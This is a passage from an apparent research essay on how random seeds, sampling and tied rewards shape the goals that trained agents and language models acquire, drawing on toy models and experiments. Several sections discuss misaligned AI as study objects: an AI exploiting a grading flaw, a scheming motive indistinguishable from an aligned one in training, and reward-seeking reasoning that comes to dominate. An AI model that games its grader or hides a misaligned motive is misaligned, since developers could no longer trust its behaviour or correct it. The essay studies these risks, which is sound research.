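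There are 2^100 (about 10^30) ways to label 100 images as odd or even, but a few tens of these labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. If we take "a few tens" to mean 50, the entropy of the recorded answers was at most about 7 bits, even if every remaining run gave a different labelling. The network has about 1.85 million weights, so its initial weights take up about 59 million bits.

Mingard and colleagues also asked how much of this concentration comes from the training algorithm. They estimated which functions would result from drawing weights at random, without training, and keeping only the draws that fit all 10,000 images. The same few functions dominated, and their probabilities were usually within a factor of ten of those under training. This suggests that most of the bias is already present in the map from weights to functions.

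Other researchers think the training algorithm plays a larger role, and batch size alone can change accuracy by up to five percentage points. This dispute matters little for counting random bits because, whatever the cause, a million random starts led mostly to a few tens of functions.

### Objections to the evidence

The figure of 7 bits covers only 100 images, and two networks that agree on those may disagree on others. Mingard and colleagues deliberately used a small test set so that functions would recur and could be counted. They found that errors on different images were nearly independent, so the entropy should grow roughly in proportion to the number of images. On 10,000 images it might reach several hundred bits, still a tiny fraction of 59 million. Most of those bits would concern which badly written digits the network misreads.

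A more serious problem is that the test images resembled the training images. The entropy per input could be much higher in unfamiliar situations, because the training data constrain behaviour much less there.

Another objection is that simplicity depends on the encoding, since almost any particular object is simple in a suitably chosen programming language. The Boolean experiments measured a function's simplicity by compressing a list of its 128 outputs in a fixed order. Mingard and colleagues reply by citing work in which other measures gave similar results, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function and how often its output changes when one input bit flips. They knew of no such comparison for the popular image datasets.

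This objection is stronger for goals. "Get the coin" is a short description in English, but an agent in a platform game receives pixels, and "move right" may be much easier to express in its weights. A developer therefore can't use simplicity bias to predict which goals are likely without knowing what is simple for the network.

The formula sets an upper limit on an output's probability but no lower limit, so a simple output can also be rare. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) treats having many simple but rare outputs as a typical sign of simplicity bias, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studies these outputs in detail.

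*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* explains why such outputs can't account for much of the total. Suppose the inputs are n bits long and x has probability 2^(−K(x) − k), which puts it k bits below the limit. Then 2^(n − K(x) − k) inputs produce x. We can specify any one of them by describing x and giving the input's place in the list of inputs that produce it. Apart from small constants, this takes

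K(x) + (n − K(x) − k) = n − k bits

Fewer than one input in 2^k has such a short description. Outputs at least 20 bits below the limit therefore have a combined probability of about one in a million.

So the reply defends the claim that random draws mostly produce outputs near the limit. But it gives no reassurance to a developer whose intended goal is simple, because that goal could still be one of the rare outputs.

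### How noise erases detail

Noise during training can also remove information from the weights. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network must work even when noise moves the weight by up to 1/8 in either direction. Values less than 1/4 apart are then indistinguishable, so the weight has only eight usable values, or 3 bits. If its random initial value contained 16 bits, the network can't rely on the other 13.

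A flat minimum is a setting of the weights where the error is low and stays low when the weights move a little. Random batches keep disturbing the weights, which makes it harder for training to stay in a narrow minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compares this noise to temperature. Its idealised model assumes that the noise is constant and equally strong in every direction. In that model, the chance of ending up in a minimum is proportional to the "evidence" for it, a quantity that is larger for a broad minimum than for a narrow one of the same depth.

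But flatness is hard to define. In networks like those of Valle Pérez and colleagues, multiplying all the weights coming into a unit by ten and dividing all those going out by ten leaves the function unchanged, but the outgoing weights then tolerate only a tenth as much noise. So a sharp minimum doesn't prove that the function is complicated. Valle Pérez and colleagues discuss this objection, along with an experiment in which a more robust measure of flatness closely tracked errors on new data. A weight's tolerance to noise still limits what it can store.

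The brain may face a similar constraint. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites estimates that a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, stores only 4 to 5 bits, and notes that coarse values survive physical noise better than precise ones.

Musat also lists several kinds of noise that tend to shrink a network's weights, including noise in the inputs, noise in the internal features and the randomness of gradient descent. Dropout, a form of feature noise, uses many random bits but may leave the finished network with less room for arbitrary detail.

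### Small weights and short descriptions

Musat's main result explains why small weights should matter. It concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can run any computer program if they have enough memory. Each weight must be a multiple of some fixed step δ. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of squared weights, measured in units of δ², among all such networks that compute f. Then

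N(f) ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One direction of the proof describes a network by listing its non-zero weights. Each value takes a fixed number of bits, but if there are m non-zero weights, each position takes about log₂ m bits, so the whole list takes about m log₂ m. In the other direction, Musat shows how to store a program of almost that many bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. A function with a description length of a million bits needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

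Musat's theorem gives a more exact reason for Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld's claim that weight decay reduces the random content of a network. K(f | A, D) can't exceed K(f) by more than a constant, so a limit on the size of the weights also limits the content that chance can supply. Arbitrary detail that doesn't improve the fit to the data only makes the weights larger. But if two options fit equally well and need equally large weights, chance can still determine which one the network learns.

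The theorem applies to the best possible network, which training may not find. Musat also asked whether random weights make short programs likely in looped networks, as they seem to in the Boolean experiments, and obtained a partial negative result. As the networks grew without limit, independently drawn weights produced either almost no networks with small weights or almost only networks that never gave an output. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues observed.

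### From simple policies to complex ones

Most of these experiments concern classifiers, but Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in agents in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They measure a policy's complexity by its local learning coefficient, λ, which is roughly how quickly the region of nearby, almost equally good weight settings shrinks as the standard for "almost equally good" gets stricter. A low λ means the weights need little precision.

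For an idealised learner that has seen n episodes, they prove that the preferred policies have a low value of

n·G + λ·log n

where G is the regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. The first term grows faster than the second. Early on, the learner can therefore prefer a simple policy with more regret, and later it switches to a complex policy with less. Suppose one policy has a λ lower by 200 and a regret higher by 0.01. The formula favours it for about the first 250,000 episodes.

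Elliott and colleagues tested this with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. They placed the cheese in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at random in the rest. They estimated λ for 25 agents with different random seeds.

| Behaviour | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
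| Goes directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Agents typically kept one kind of behaviour for a long time, then switched quickly to the next. If training stopped at the middle stage, the agent would have a corner-seeking goal, which simplicity would explain better than chance would. With some other settings, the random seed affected whether an agent went through this stage.

During the last stage, λ gradually fell while the policy stayed almost the same. Training was finding simpler ways to represent behaviour the agent already had, much as noise and weight decay are supposed to do. But Elliott and colleagues have not yet derived how ordinary training relates to their idealised learner, so the agreement between the two is only qualitative.

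### From functions to goals

With the method and data fixed, the random bits determine the function, and the function determines the goal. Neither step can add entropy, so

H(goal) ≤ H(function) ≤ H(random bits)

The middle term counts only functions that training on the data can produce. It is the relevant limit on how much chance contributes to a goal on average, and the digit experiment suggests it can be millions of times smaller than the number of bits drawn.

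The entropy of the goal can be even smaller. If the cheese is three squares to the left and four squares up, the mouse has 35 shortest paths to it. Two agents that always take different paths compute different functions but have the same goal.

For this purpose, the function has to include what the agent does in unfamiliar situations. Measured only on the maze agents' behaviour in training, the entropy would have seemed near zero, but the seed contributed about one bit to their choice between red and green. Simplicity bias would not necessarily remove that bit, since a preference for red takes about as long to describe as a preference for green.

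## How chance decides between goals that earn equal reward

Suppose a mouse can reach cheese through a left door or a right door, or stay where it is and get nothing. The mouse earns the same reward through either door, and a preference for either takes equally long to describe. Reinforcement learning can still produce a mouse that strongly prefers one door.

### The likelier action pulls ahead

A softmax policy gives each action i a parameter θ_i and picks that action with probability

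π_i = e^(θ_i) / Σ_j e^(θ_j)

If action i earns reward r_i, the average reward is J = Σ_j π_j r_j. Policy-gradient training moves each parameter in the direction that raises J. Increasing θ_i slightly raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers each other probability π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂J/∂θ_i = π_i (r_i − J)

The term in brackets is the action's advantage, which is how much better the action does than the current average. An action's parameter therefore moves in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

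Suppose the mouse starts with probabilities of 0.1 for left, 0.1 for right and 0.8 for staying, so its average reward is 0.2. Each door has an advantage of 0.8, so its parameter rises at the rate 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The parameter for staying changes at the rate 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The two doors' probabilities stay equal, and the mouse ends up choosing each door half the time.

If the mouse starts with 0.11 for left and 0.09 for right, the doors still have equal advantages, but the left parameter now rises at 0.088 and the right at 0.072. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, proved in 2026 that such a lead always grows. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is θ_left − θ_right, and it changes at the rate

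(π_left − π_right)(1 − J)

This is positive as long as left is ahead and the mouse sometimes fails. The sum of the three parameters and the difference e^(−θ_right) − e^(−θ_left) stay constant during training, and together they determine the parameters' whole path.

| Chance of staying | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
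| 10% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.1 |

With unlimited training, the mouse would end up using only the left-hand door. But the updates shrink as the failure rate falls, so each tenfold drop in failures takes roughly ten times as long as the one before. A mouse whose training stops at 1% failures still uses the right-hand door about a fifth of the time.

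### Sampling breaks the tie

Real training doesn't compute the exact gradient. It draws a group of G actions, compares their rewards and updates the policy from those. For a common rule called RLOO, Geodesic gives the update as

change in θ_i = η (n_i / G)(r_i − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, n_i is the number of times action i came up and r̄ is the average reward in the group.

In the mouse example with an exact tie, a group of eight and a learning rate of 1, suppose the draws are two lefts, no rights and six stays. Then r̄ is 0.25. The parameter for left rises by 0.19, the one for right doesn't change and the one for staying falls by 0.19. The new probabilities are about 0.137 for left, 0.113 for right and 0.750 for staying. The probability of right rose a little because the probability of staying fell, but left is now 21% more likely than right, and its lead tends to grow from here.

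About two thirds of first groups break the tie this way. Another 17% contain only stays, so every reward is zero and nothing changes. In the rest, left and right come up equally often.

Larger groups reduce the random gap between the door parameters, which after the first update is typically about 0.11 for a group of eight and 0.013 for a group of 800. A lower learning rate also reduces the gap, even if training takes more steps to cover the same distance, because the random pushes have more chances to cancel. The accumulated gap grows roughly with the square root of η/G, where η is the learning rate and G is the group size. Geodesic's simulations show the same trend, where runs from a tied start spread out widely when groups are small and the learning rate is high, and less when groups are large and the rate is low.

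The process stops when every action in a group earns the same reward, because r_i − r̄ is then zero for all of them and the parameters don't change. At a failure rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain only successes. The mouse then keeps whatever preference it has, because nothing in the reward pushes it back towards a tie. This differs from genetic drift, in which the frequency of a neutral variant keeps changing at random for as long as the population reproduces.

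Chance has less lasting influence when the rewards differ. Geodesic considers an AI that can attempt a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or exploit a flaw in the grading, which always works. If the AI starts with a probability of 0.15 for the honest method, 0.05 for the exploit and 0.8 for failing outright, the average reward is 0.17. The honest method's parameter then rises faster (0.15 × 0.63 = 0.095) than the exploit's (0.05 × 0.83 = 0.042), although the honest method earns less. Once the average reward gets close to 0.8, however, the honest method has almost no advantage left, while the exploit still has 0.2. With enough further training on the exact gradient, the AI always ends up using the exploit. With sampled groups, even a start that looks safe can lead to the exploit early if the first few groups happen to contain it.

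### Motives that act alike in training

Two different motives could also earn equal reward. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* distinguishes exploring actions (what a model does) from exploring motivations (why it does it), and argues that the reward determines motivations much less than it determines actions.

Geodesic's toy model makes this exact. The AI has three "cognitive patterns". An ineffective one usually fails the task. An aligned one and a misaligned one succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned one behaves differently in new situations. If pattern z leads to action a with probability p(a | z), its effective reward is

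r(z) = Σ_a p(a | z) r(a)

The aligned and misaligned patterns have equal effective rewards, so the three patterns follow the same equations as left, right and stay. Geodesic varied the starting mixture of the aligned and misaligned patterns and found that the AI acted identically during training in every run. Only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern behaved well in the new situations. More training on the same tasks wouldn't correct the other runs, because it would enlarge whichever pattern was already larger.

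Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that large language models behave like this. The toy model gives each motive its own parameter, whereas motives in a real network share weights, so an update to one could easily change another. Geodesic also suggests that the motives may not earn exactly equal reward. A scheming motive might occasionally lead the model to defect, so it would predict good behaviour slightly less well than a sincere motive, and training would gradually favour the sincere one.

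One experiment on language models is close to the theory. As Geodesic describes it, Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of transcripts, so that each model began reinforcement learning as a known blend of policies. Reinforcement learning then amplified the policies in the blend much as the equations predict. The experiment supports the mechanism, but because the researchers built in the competing motives on purpose, it doesn't show how often motives nearly tie in ordinary training.

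*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes sixty training runs in which a small language model graded its own answers. The runs ended with noticeably different personas, although they all began from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. This demonstration is looser than one with a fixed reward because the grader changed along with the model, so early accidents could alter the reward as well as the policy.

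### How many bits a tie adds

If chance settles a tie among m options, it adds at most log₂(m) bits of information to the goal, because someone with the method and the data could in principle list the options and would then need only the winner's position on the list. A tie between two motives adds at most one bit, and a tie among eight adds at most three. The average is lower if the options are not equally likely.

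This count includes only which option the agent favours. Recording exactly how often a half-trained mouse uses each door would take more bits, but most of them would have little to do with what the mouse consistently favours.

The bits from several ties add up only if the ties are independent. Ten independent two-way ties give 1,024 equally likely combinations, or ten bits. If the same early random draws settle all ten, only two combinations are possible and the total is one bit, even though the two kinds of agent differ in ten ways.

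A language model's traits seem unlikely to change fully independently of one another during training. A single answer has a tone, a format, a style of argument and an attitude to the user, and when the answer earns a high reward, training makes all of these more common.

The bits that decide between the goals may also come from before reinforcement learning. A model usually starts reinforcement learning with a clear lean towards one goal, and with large groups that lean almost entirely determines the result. The final preference contains no noise if the lean came from the pre-training text. If the lean came from the pre-training random seed, the preference does come from noise, but that noise entered months before the first reward.

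### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. When path dependence is high, what a network learns first affects what it learns later, and small changes early in training can alter how the final model handles unfamiliar situations. When it is low, training produces much the same result regardless of these details, and late changes may erase what the network learned early.

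Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence down into separate questions, two of which matter most for goals: whether a developer can predict the final model from the half-trained one, and whether a developer can predict it from a different run with slightly different settings. They suspect that if the answer to one is yes, the answer to the other is usually no, because a network that keeps its early features also keeps early accidents, but they leave this open. If they are right, a developer who checks a model's goal halfway through training could rely on the result when path dependence is high, though another laboratory following the same recipe might get a different goal.

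Path dependence doesn't always involve chance. If the data make every run learn A before B, the order may matter a great deal but never vary. The number of possible endpoints also limits how much random content a process can add. A process with only two endpoints adds at most one bit, even if it is extremely sensitive to early noise.

The evidence in the post's comments is mixed. One commenter cites work on "ossification", in which early training leaves a network less able to learn from later data. Another notes that language models of many sizes form induction heads, small circuits that continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. A third doubts that one answer holds for all of machine learning, and proposes treating path dependence as a property of each training process that developers could choose to raise or lower. This third view fits the results best. Elliott and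 colleagues' simulated mouse abandoned its corner-seeking goal late in training, a case of low path dependence, while the choice between red and green in the maze appears to persist.

The two-door example shows why early accidents would matter more than late ones. Raising the left parameter very slightly from the exact tie at the start creates a gap between the doors that grows about sevenfold by the time failures have fallen to 1%. The same change made when failures have already fallen to 10% creates a gap that only about doubles by then.

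But sevenfold growth is far too little to explain the results of Kwok and colleagues, or of Summers and Dinneen (2021), in which changing one weight or one bit early on led a deep network to a very different solution. It would turn a rounding error of one part in a billion into only seven parts in a billion. The extra growth in these classifiers must come from the way layers of weights interact, which a three-parameter model leaves out.

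In reinforcement learning, rounding errors can also make two runs diverge through sampling. The computer picks an action by comparing a random number with the action's probability. If the random number falls very close to the boundary, a rounding error can change which door the mouse tries. The next update then differs by the full 0.1 or so, and the two runs collect different experience from then on.

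### Separating chance from selection

A trait can spread through selection, because it correlates with reward, or through drift, because it happened to appear in samples that were rewarded. An equation George Price published in 1970 to study evolution helps distinguish the two. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for a language model in a few lines.

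Let p(x) be the probability that the model produces output x before an update, p′(x) the probability after it, and ω(x) = p′(x)/p(x) the factor by which the probability changed. Let s(x) be a score for how strongly x shows some trait, such as flattery. All averages below are weighted by p(x).

1. The average trait level is T = average of s before the update, and T′ = average of ωs after it, because multiplying by ω turns the old probabilities into the new ones.
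2. The change is therefore ΔT = average of ωs − average of s.
3. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω is 1. This lets us write the last term as (average of ω) × (average of s).
4. What remains is the definition of a covariance, so ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

If the score of a given output can change between versions of the model, as it can when the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, the equation gains a second term, the average of ωΔs. This term is zero for traits of the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

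Soubki and colleagues follow biologists in calling Cov(ω, s) the selection term, but it also includes drift, because ω measures the effect of the update whether selection or chance caused it. In the worked example with two lefts and no rights, if left scores +1, right −1 and staying 0, the trait level rises from 0 to about 0.023, and the Price equation assigns the whole change to the selection term. But the doors earn equal reward, and training was equally likely to draw a group with two rights and no lefts. To isolate selection, one can average ω over all the groups that training might have drawn and take the covariance of that average with s. For left against right, this covariance is zero, so the whole change is drift.

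Trait hitchhiking, as Soubki and colleagues call it, is selection in this narrower sense. A trait that doesn't affect reward can spread because it tends to appear in the outputs that earn reward. They first show this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where reward depended on a hidden quality and not on the trait. The trait became more common during training when it was concentrated among high-quality actions, and less common when it was concentrated among low-quality ones.

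Soubki and colleagues ran their main test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint, which was an answer suggested by "another person", but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. To measure how much a model followed hints, they gave it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, and checked whether its answer changed with the hint.

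Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end. The summed Price estimates matched the measured changes to within 0.033 in every condition.

We'd expect this pattern from the data. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, but one that is right 90% of the time helps a model that is weak at calculation earn reward. Following hints is therefore closer to the coin-free shortcut in CoinRun than to an accident, and it would add little random content to a goal. It is also a fairly mild case of hitchhiking, since the trait itself helped the model earn reward.

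The second experiment provides more evidence about drift. Soubki and colleagues trained a two-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally rose, those that correlated negatively generally fell, and five controls with almost no correlation stayed close to their initial levels, apart from some temporary changes. If drift were strong, the controls should also have moved away from their initial levels. But the training lasted only 20 updates, and the researchers chose the features without considering whether they were related to goals.

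The Price equation can describe these changes only after they have happened, because computing ω requires the model from both before and after the update.

### Rewards that are pure noise

Drift would be easiest to see in a training run without selection. Shao and colleagues (2025) came close to this by rewarding language models at random, and found that some still improved at mathematics.

The rise in mathematics scores is surprising because random rewards don't favor any action. If rewards don't depend on actions, the RLOO update to each parameter averages zero. A single run can still change the model a lot. Random rewards vary within each group, so the updates continue even when the model succeeds, and an action that becomes rare by chance has few opportunities to recover. These effects would explain why runs differ, but not why mathematics scores should rise more than they fall.

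Researchers disagree about why training with random rewards can improve a model. Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a probability, favours outputs that were already likely. Others have argued that clipping can't explain the gains, and that accurate models improve because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. A third group suspected that the test problems had leaked into the models' training data.

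Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these ideas on saved versions of OLMo-2, an openly released model with seven billion weights. They found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so leaked answers can't fully explain the improvement. They then took one version from the end of pre-training and another from early in "mid-training", the next stage, when the model begins to see more carefully chosen data. They had each version produce a set of responses and assigned those responses random rewards. They then trained both versions on both sets, with 16 runs for each combination.

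| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best accuracy after | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from identical responses with identical rewards, so the gain must depend partly on the starting model and not only on the quality of the responses. Mao and colleagues think this model already had a skill it was not yet using, and that some random updates made the skill easier to use.

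The prompt matters too. They trained a slightly later version on prompts with strings of random tokens in place of questions. When the prompts began with an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs.

The second row of the table shows the effect of chance most clearly. The best run gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the mean gain across 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. The rewards were random and held no information about arithmetic, so the skill can't have come from them. But chance decided whether the model came to use it.

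If goals work the same way, noise in a reward would usually amplify a motive that pre-training had already made available, in some runs and not in others, and would rarely create a new one. This is an analogy, since arithmetic accuracy is a skill and not a goal, but the mechanism that Mao and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the kind of behaviour being amplified.

### More varied training

A developer might train on many kinds of task in the hope that fewer goals will earn equal reward, leaving less to chance. Training reinforces a habit that works in every environment more often than a trick that works in only one.

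*Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which an AI can earn reward in each environment either through a local skill or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. Which approach comes to dominate depends on how well the AI initially does with each, how fast it improves at each, and how well progress transfers between environments. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do, it eventually dominates as environments are added. The less often the AI reasons about reward at the start, the more environments this takes, and plotting the number required against that initial frequency on logarithmic scales gives close to a straight line.

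The model assumes that getting better at the local skill doesn't help with reward-seeking, though the post describes this assumption as unrealistic. One commenter objects that generality isn't unique to reward-seeking, since arithmetic also transfers well.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a shared formal framework for testing arguments of this kind. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models.

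If the toy model is right, varied training environments replace many small accidents with one systematic result, but they don't remove every tie. An AI that sincerely wants to help and an AI that wants high reward may both do well in every environment on the list, and adding more environments of the same kind would reward both equally. Which of the two goals the AI ends up with could still depend on chance, and the outcome would affect its behaviour everywhere.

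### When models learn from other models

Most random choices in a training run don't affect later runs. They can if the model's output ends up in its successors' training data. This happened with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models, although selection rather than chance started it.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works out what happens when this loop repeats. In the simplest version, a model learns how often each word occurs in a body of text, then writes a new batch of M words by drawing from those frequencies. The batch replaces a fraction α of the old text, and the next model learns from the result. If a word has frequency μ, then in the next generation

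average frequency = μ

variance = α² μ(1 − μ) / M

With α = 1, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher model, the standard description of genetic drift. No word has an advantage, but rare words can disappear by chance. A word that makes up a fraction μ of the text has a (1 − μ)^M chance of not appearing in a batch of M words. For a one-in-a-million word and a batch of a million words, that chance is about 37%. If the word is missing and the batch replaces all the old text, the word is lost permanently, because the next model gives it a probability of zero.

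Riis also ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Over ten generations of 120,000 words, rare two-word contexts disappeared, so the model more often had to predict from a single preceding word, and its prose became more generic. Large language models, unlike this model, give unseen phrases some probability, so they should lose rare forms less abruptly.

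Selecting which text to publish can counteract the loss of structure. Riis proves that structure a short-memory model can't produce survives indefinitely if people or automated checks let through only text that meets a quality standard requiring it. The structure fades if everything the models write is published.

The variance formula suggests that this kind of drift matters mostly for rare goal tendencies. Suppose half of all relevant passages express one attitude and half express another, and each generation has a million independent passages that completely replace the previous ones. After a hundred generations, the typical drift from an even split is only half a percentage point. With a thousand passages per generation, it is about 1.6 points after one generation and 16 after a hundred. An attitude that appears in just a few documents could vanish in one generation.

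## Game-playing agents retrained with a new random seed

The experiment with red and green lines began as an attempt to explain an earlier result. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved similarly, so the agents seemed to have learned to follow colour rather than shape.

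Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the comparison between the line and the gem wasn't quite fair. The agent saw each maze as a 64 × 64 pixel image, which left only two or three pixels per square in the largest mazes. At this resolution the line vanished completely about half the time, so the agent couldn't see it to choose it. The gem vanished only about 20% of the time.

They therefore rebuilt the task with a 5 × 5 maze, no dead ends and clearly visible objects in pure colours. This also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics chip to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

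### Measuring a preference

For most conditions, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each and tested them all on the same 1,000 new mazes. They measured an agent's preference as the share of mazes in which it reached one object before the other. Because the maze is so small, an agent sometimes steps on the second object by accident. When they made that object invisible, an agent still stepped on it about 20% of the time on its way to the line, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

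The researchers also recorded how long each agent took, because an agent moving at random can reach either object by luck. A trained agent needs about 4 steps on average, and a random one about 96. Seeds can greatly affect skill. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents with similar training records reached between 26% and 67% of their test goals, depending on the seed.

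A new seed can also change how an agent pursues a goal without changing the goal. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) describes simulated robot arms that all learned to move a block to its target. One pushed and flicked the block, while another gently picked it up.

### Three colour channels

In the rebuilt maze, most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, even though they had all learned the same task by the same method.

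Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agent receives an image, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and it earns the same reward each way.

On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red channel. An agent that relies on that channel will go to the yellow gem, so it seems to follow colour. In the green channel, the line and the gem are equally bright, so an agent that relies on that channel can tell them apart only by shape. If it goes to the line, it seems to follow shape.

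The original backgrounds had textures with unequal amounts of the three colours, which may be why red and green lines gave different results. With black backgrounds and 100 new agents, the results for the two colours were much more similar. These agents split about evenly when choosing between a red line and a green one. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both colour channels. Some of those that preferred red also navigated less well.

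If the channel explains these preferences, an agent's choice between the red and green lines should predict its choice between the red line and the yellow gem. The relationship was fairly strong (R² = 0.56), but the first preference left 44% of the variation in the second unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

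Another result doesn't fit the explanation well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible in only one colour channel, on a black background. They expected all the agents to generalise alike, but the agents split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and they don't explain why. Possibly the agents never met a goal in the green channel, so training never corrected the response to green set by their random initial weights. The extra green in the yellow line might then attract some agents and repel others.

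The seed changed both the initial weights and the mazes an agent trained on, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. If ties break as they do in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a small early lead for one channel would tend to grow, whether it came from the weights or the mazes.

Designers can change which goal an agent is likely to learn by changing the format of its input. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a maze in which the cheese and a dish usually share a square during training, but only the cheese earns reward. The agent receives the cheese's position in one input channel. When the dish also had one channel, agents learned fairly well to seek the cheese, even if the two were in different squares in only a few training mazes. Repeating the dish's position in more channels made ordinary training much more likely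 to produce agents that sought the dish.

The paper reports averages over seeds, so it doesn't show how individual agents split. Suppose a change of format moves the odds from 50–50 to 95–5 in favour of the dish. The entropy of the outcome then falls from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so chance contributes less to the goal, but agents learn the wrong goal more often.

### From splits to bits

The even split between red and green has 1 bit of entropy. With "no strong preference" as a third outcome, the entropy is at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

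Testing the same agents on more pairs of objects adds less information than one might expect, because the regression suggests that a single choice of channel affects more than one preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, to look for rare behaviour. White appears in all three colour channels, which gives agents more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects and found several kinds of behaviour that appeared in only one agent. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another was strongly drawn to purple lines, but performed worse than a random agent when each of the two lines appeared in only one channel.

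A one-in-512 outcome carries log₂ 512 = 9 bits of surprise, so an efficient code would use 9 bits for it. But if we record only whether an agent prefers white gems, the entropy, or average surprise, is about 0.02 bits.

The figure of 9 bits is also uncertain. It rests on a single case in 512 runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92, or 14 to 6.5 bits of surprise. The researchers also searched a large set of measurements for anything unusual, so they were likely to find something unique. But the white-gem preference is unlikely to be a measurement error, since each test covered 1,000 mazes.

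The figures of 1 bit and 9 bits measure only how much information it takes to pick out one goal from those the training can produce, so neither implies that the goal itself takes long to describe. For example, getting nine heads in a row has a one-in-512 chance, which also corresponds to 9 bits, but "nine heads" is a short description.

All the seeds named in the paper have at most four digits. If every seed used was below 10,000, the choice of seed could contribute at most 13.3 bits of randomness, though hardware noise might add some.

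The number of runs limits how much entropy such an experiment can show. If researchers estimate entropy by counting how often each goal appears, N runs can yield at most log₂ N bits, because at most N different goals can appear. The limit is about 6.6 bits for 100 agents and 9 bits for 512. Demonstrating 20 bits this way would take at least a million runs.

### Preferences that follow from training history

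The choice between two colour channels is a near tie, so chance has its strongest effect there. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked how well an agent's training history predicts its preferences. Their agents learned to reach a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Some learned one goal and others learned two in succession, with 3 million steps per goal. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward.

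This produced 298 agents, each with a different training history. Each agent was then tested on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that had never been a training goal.

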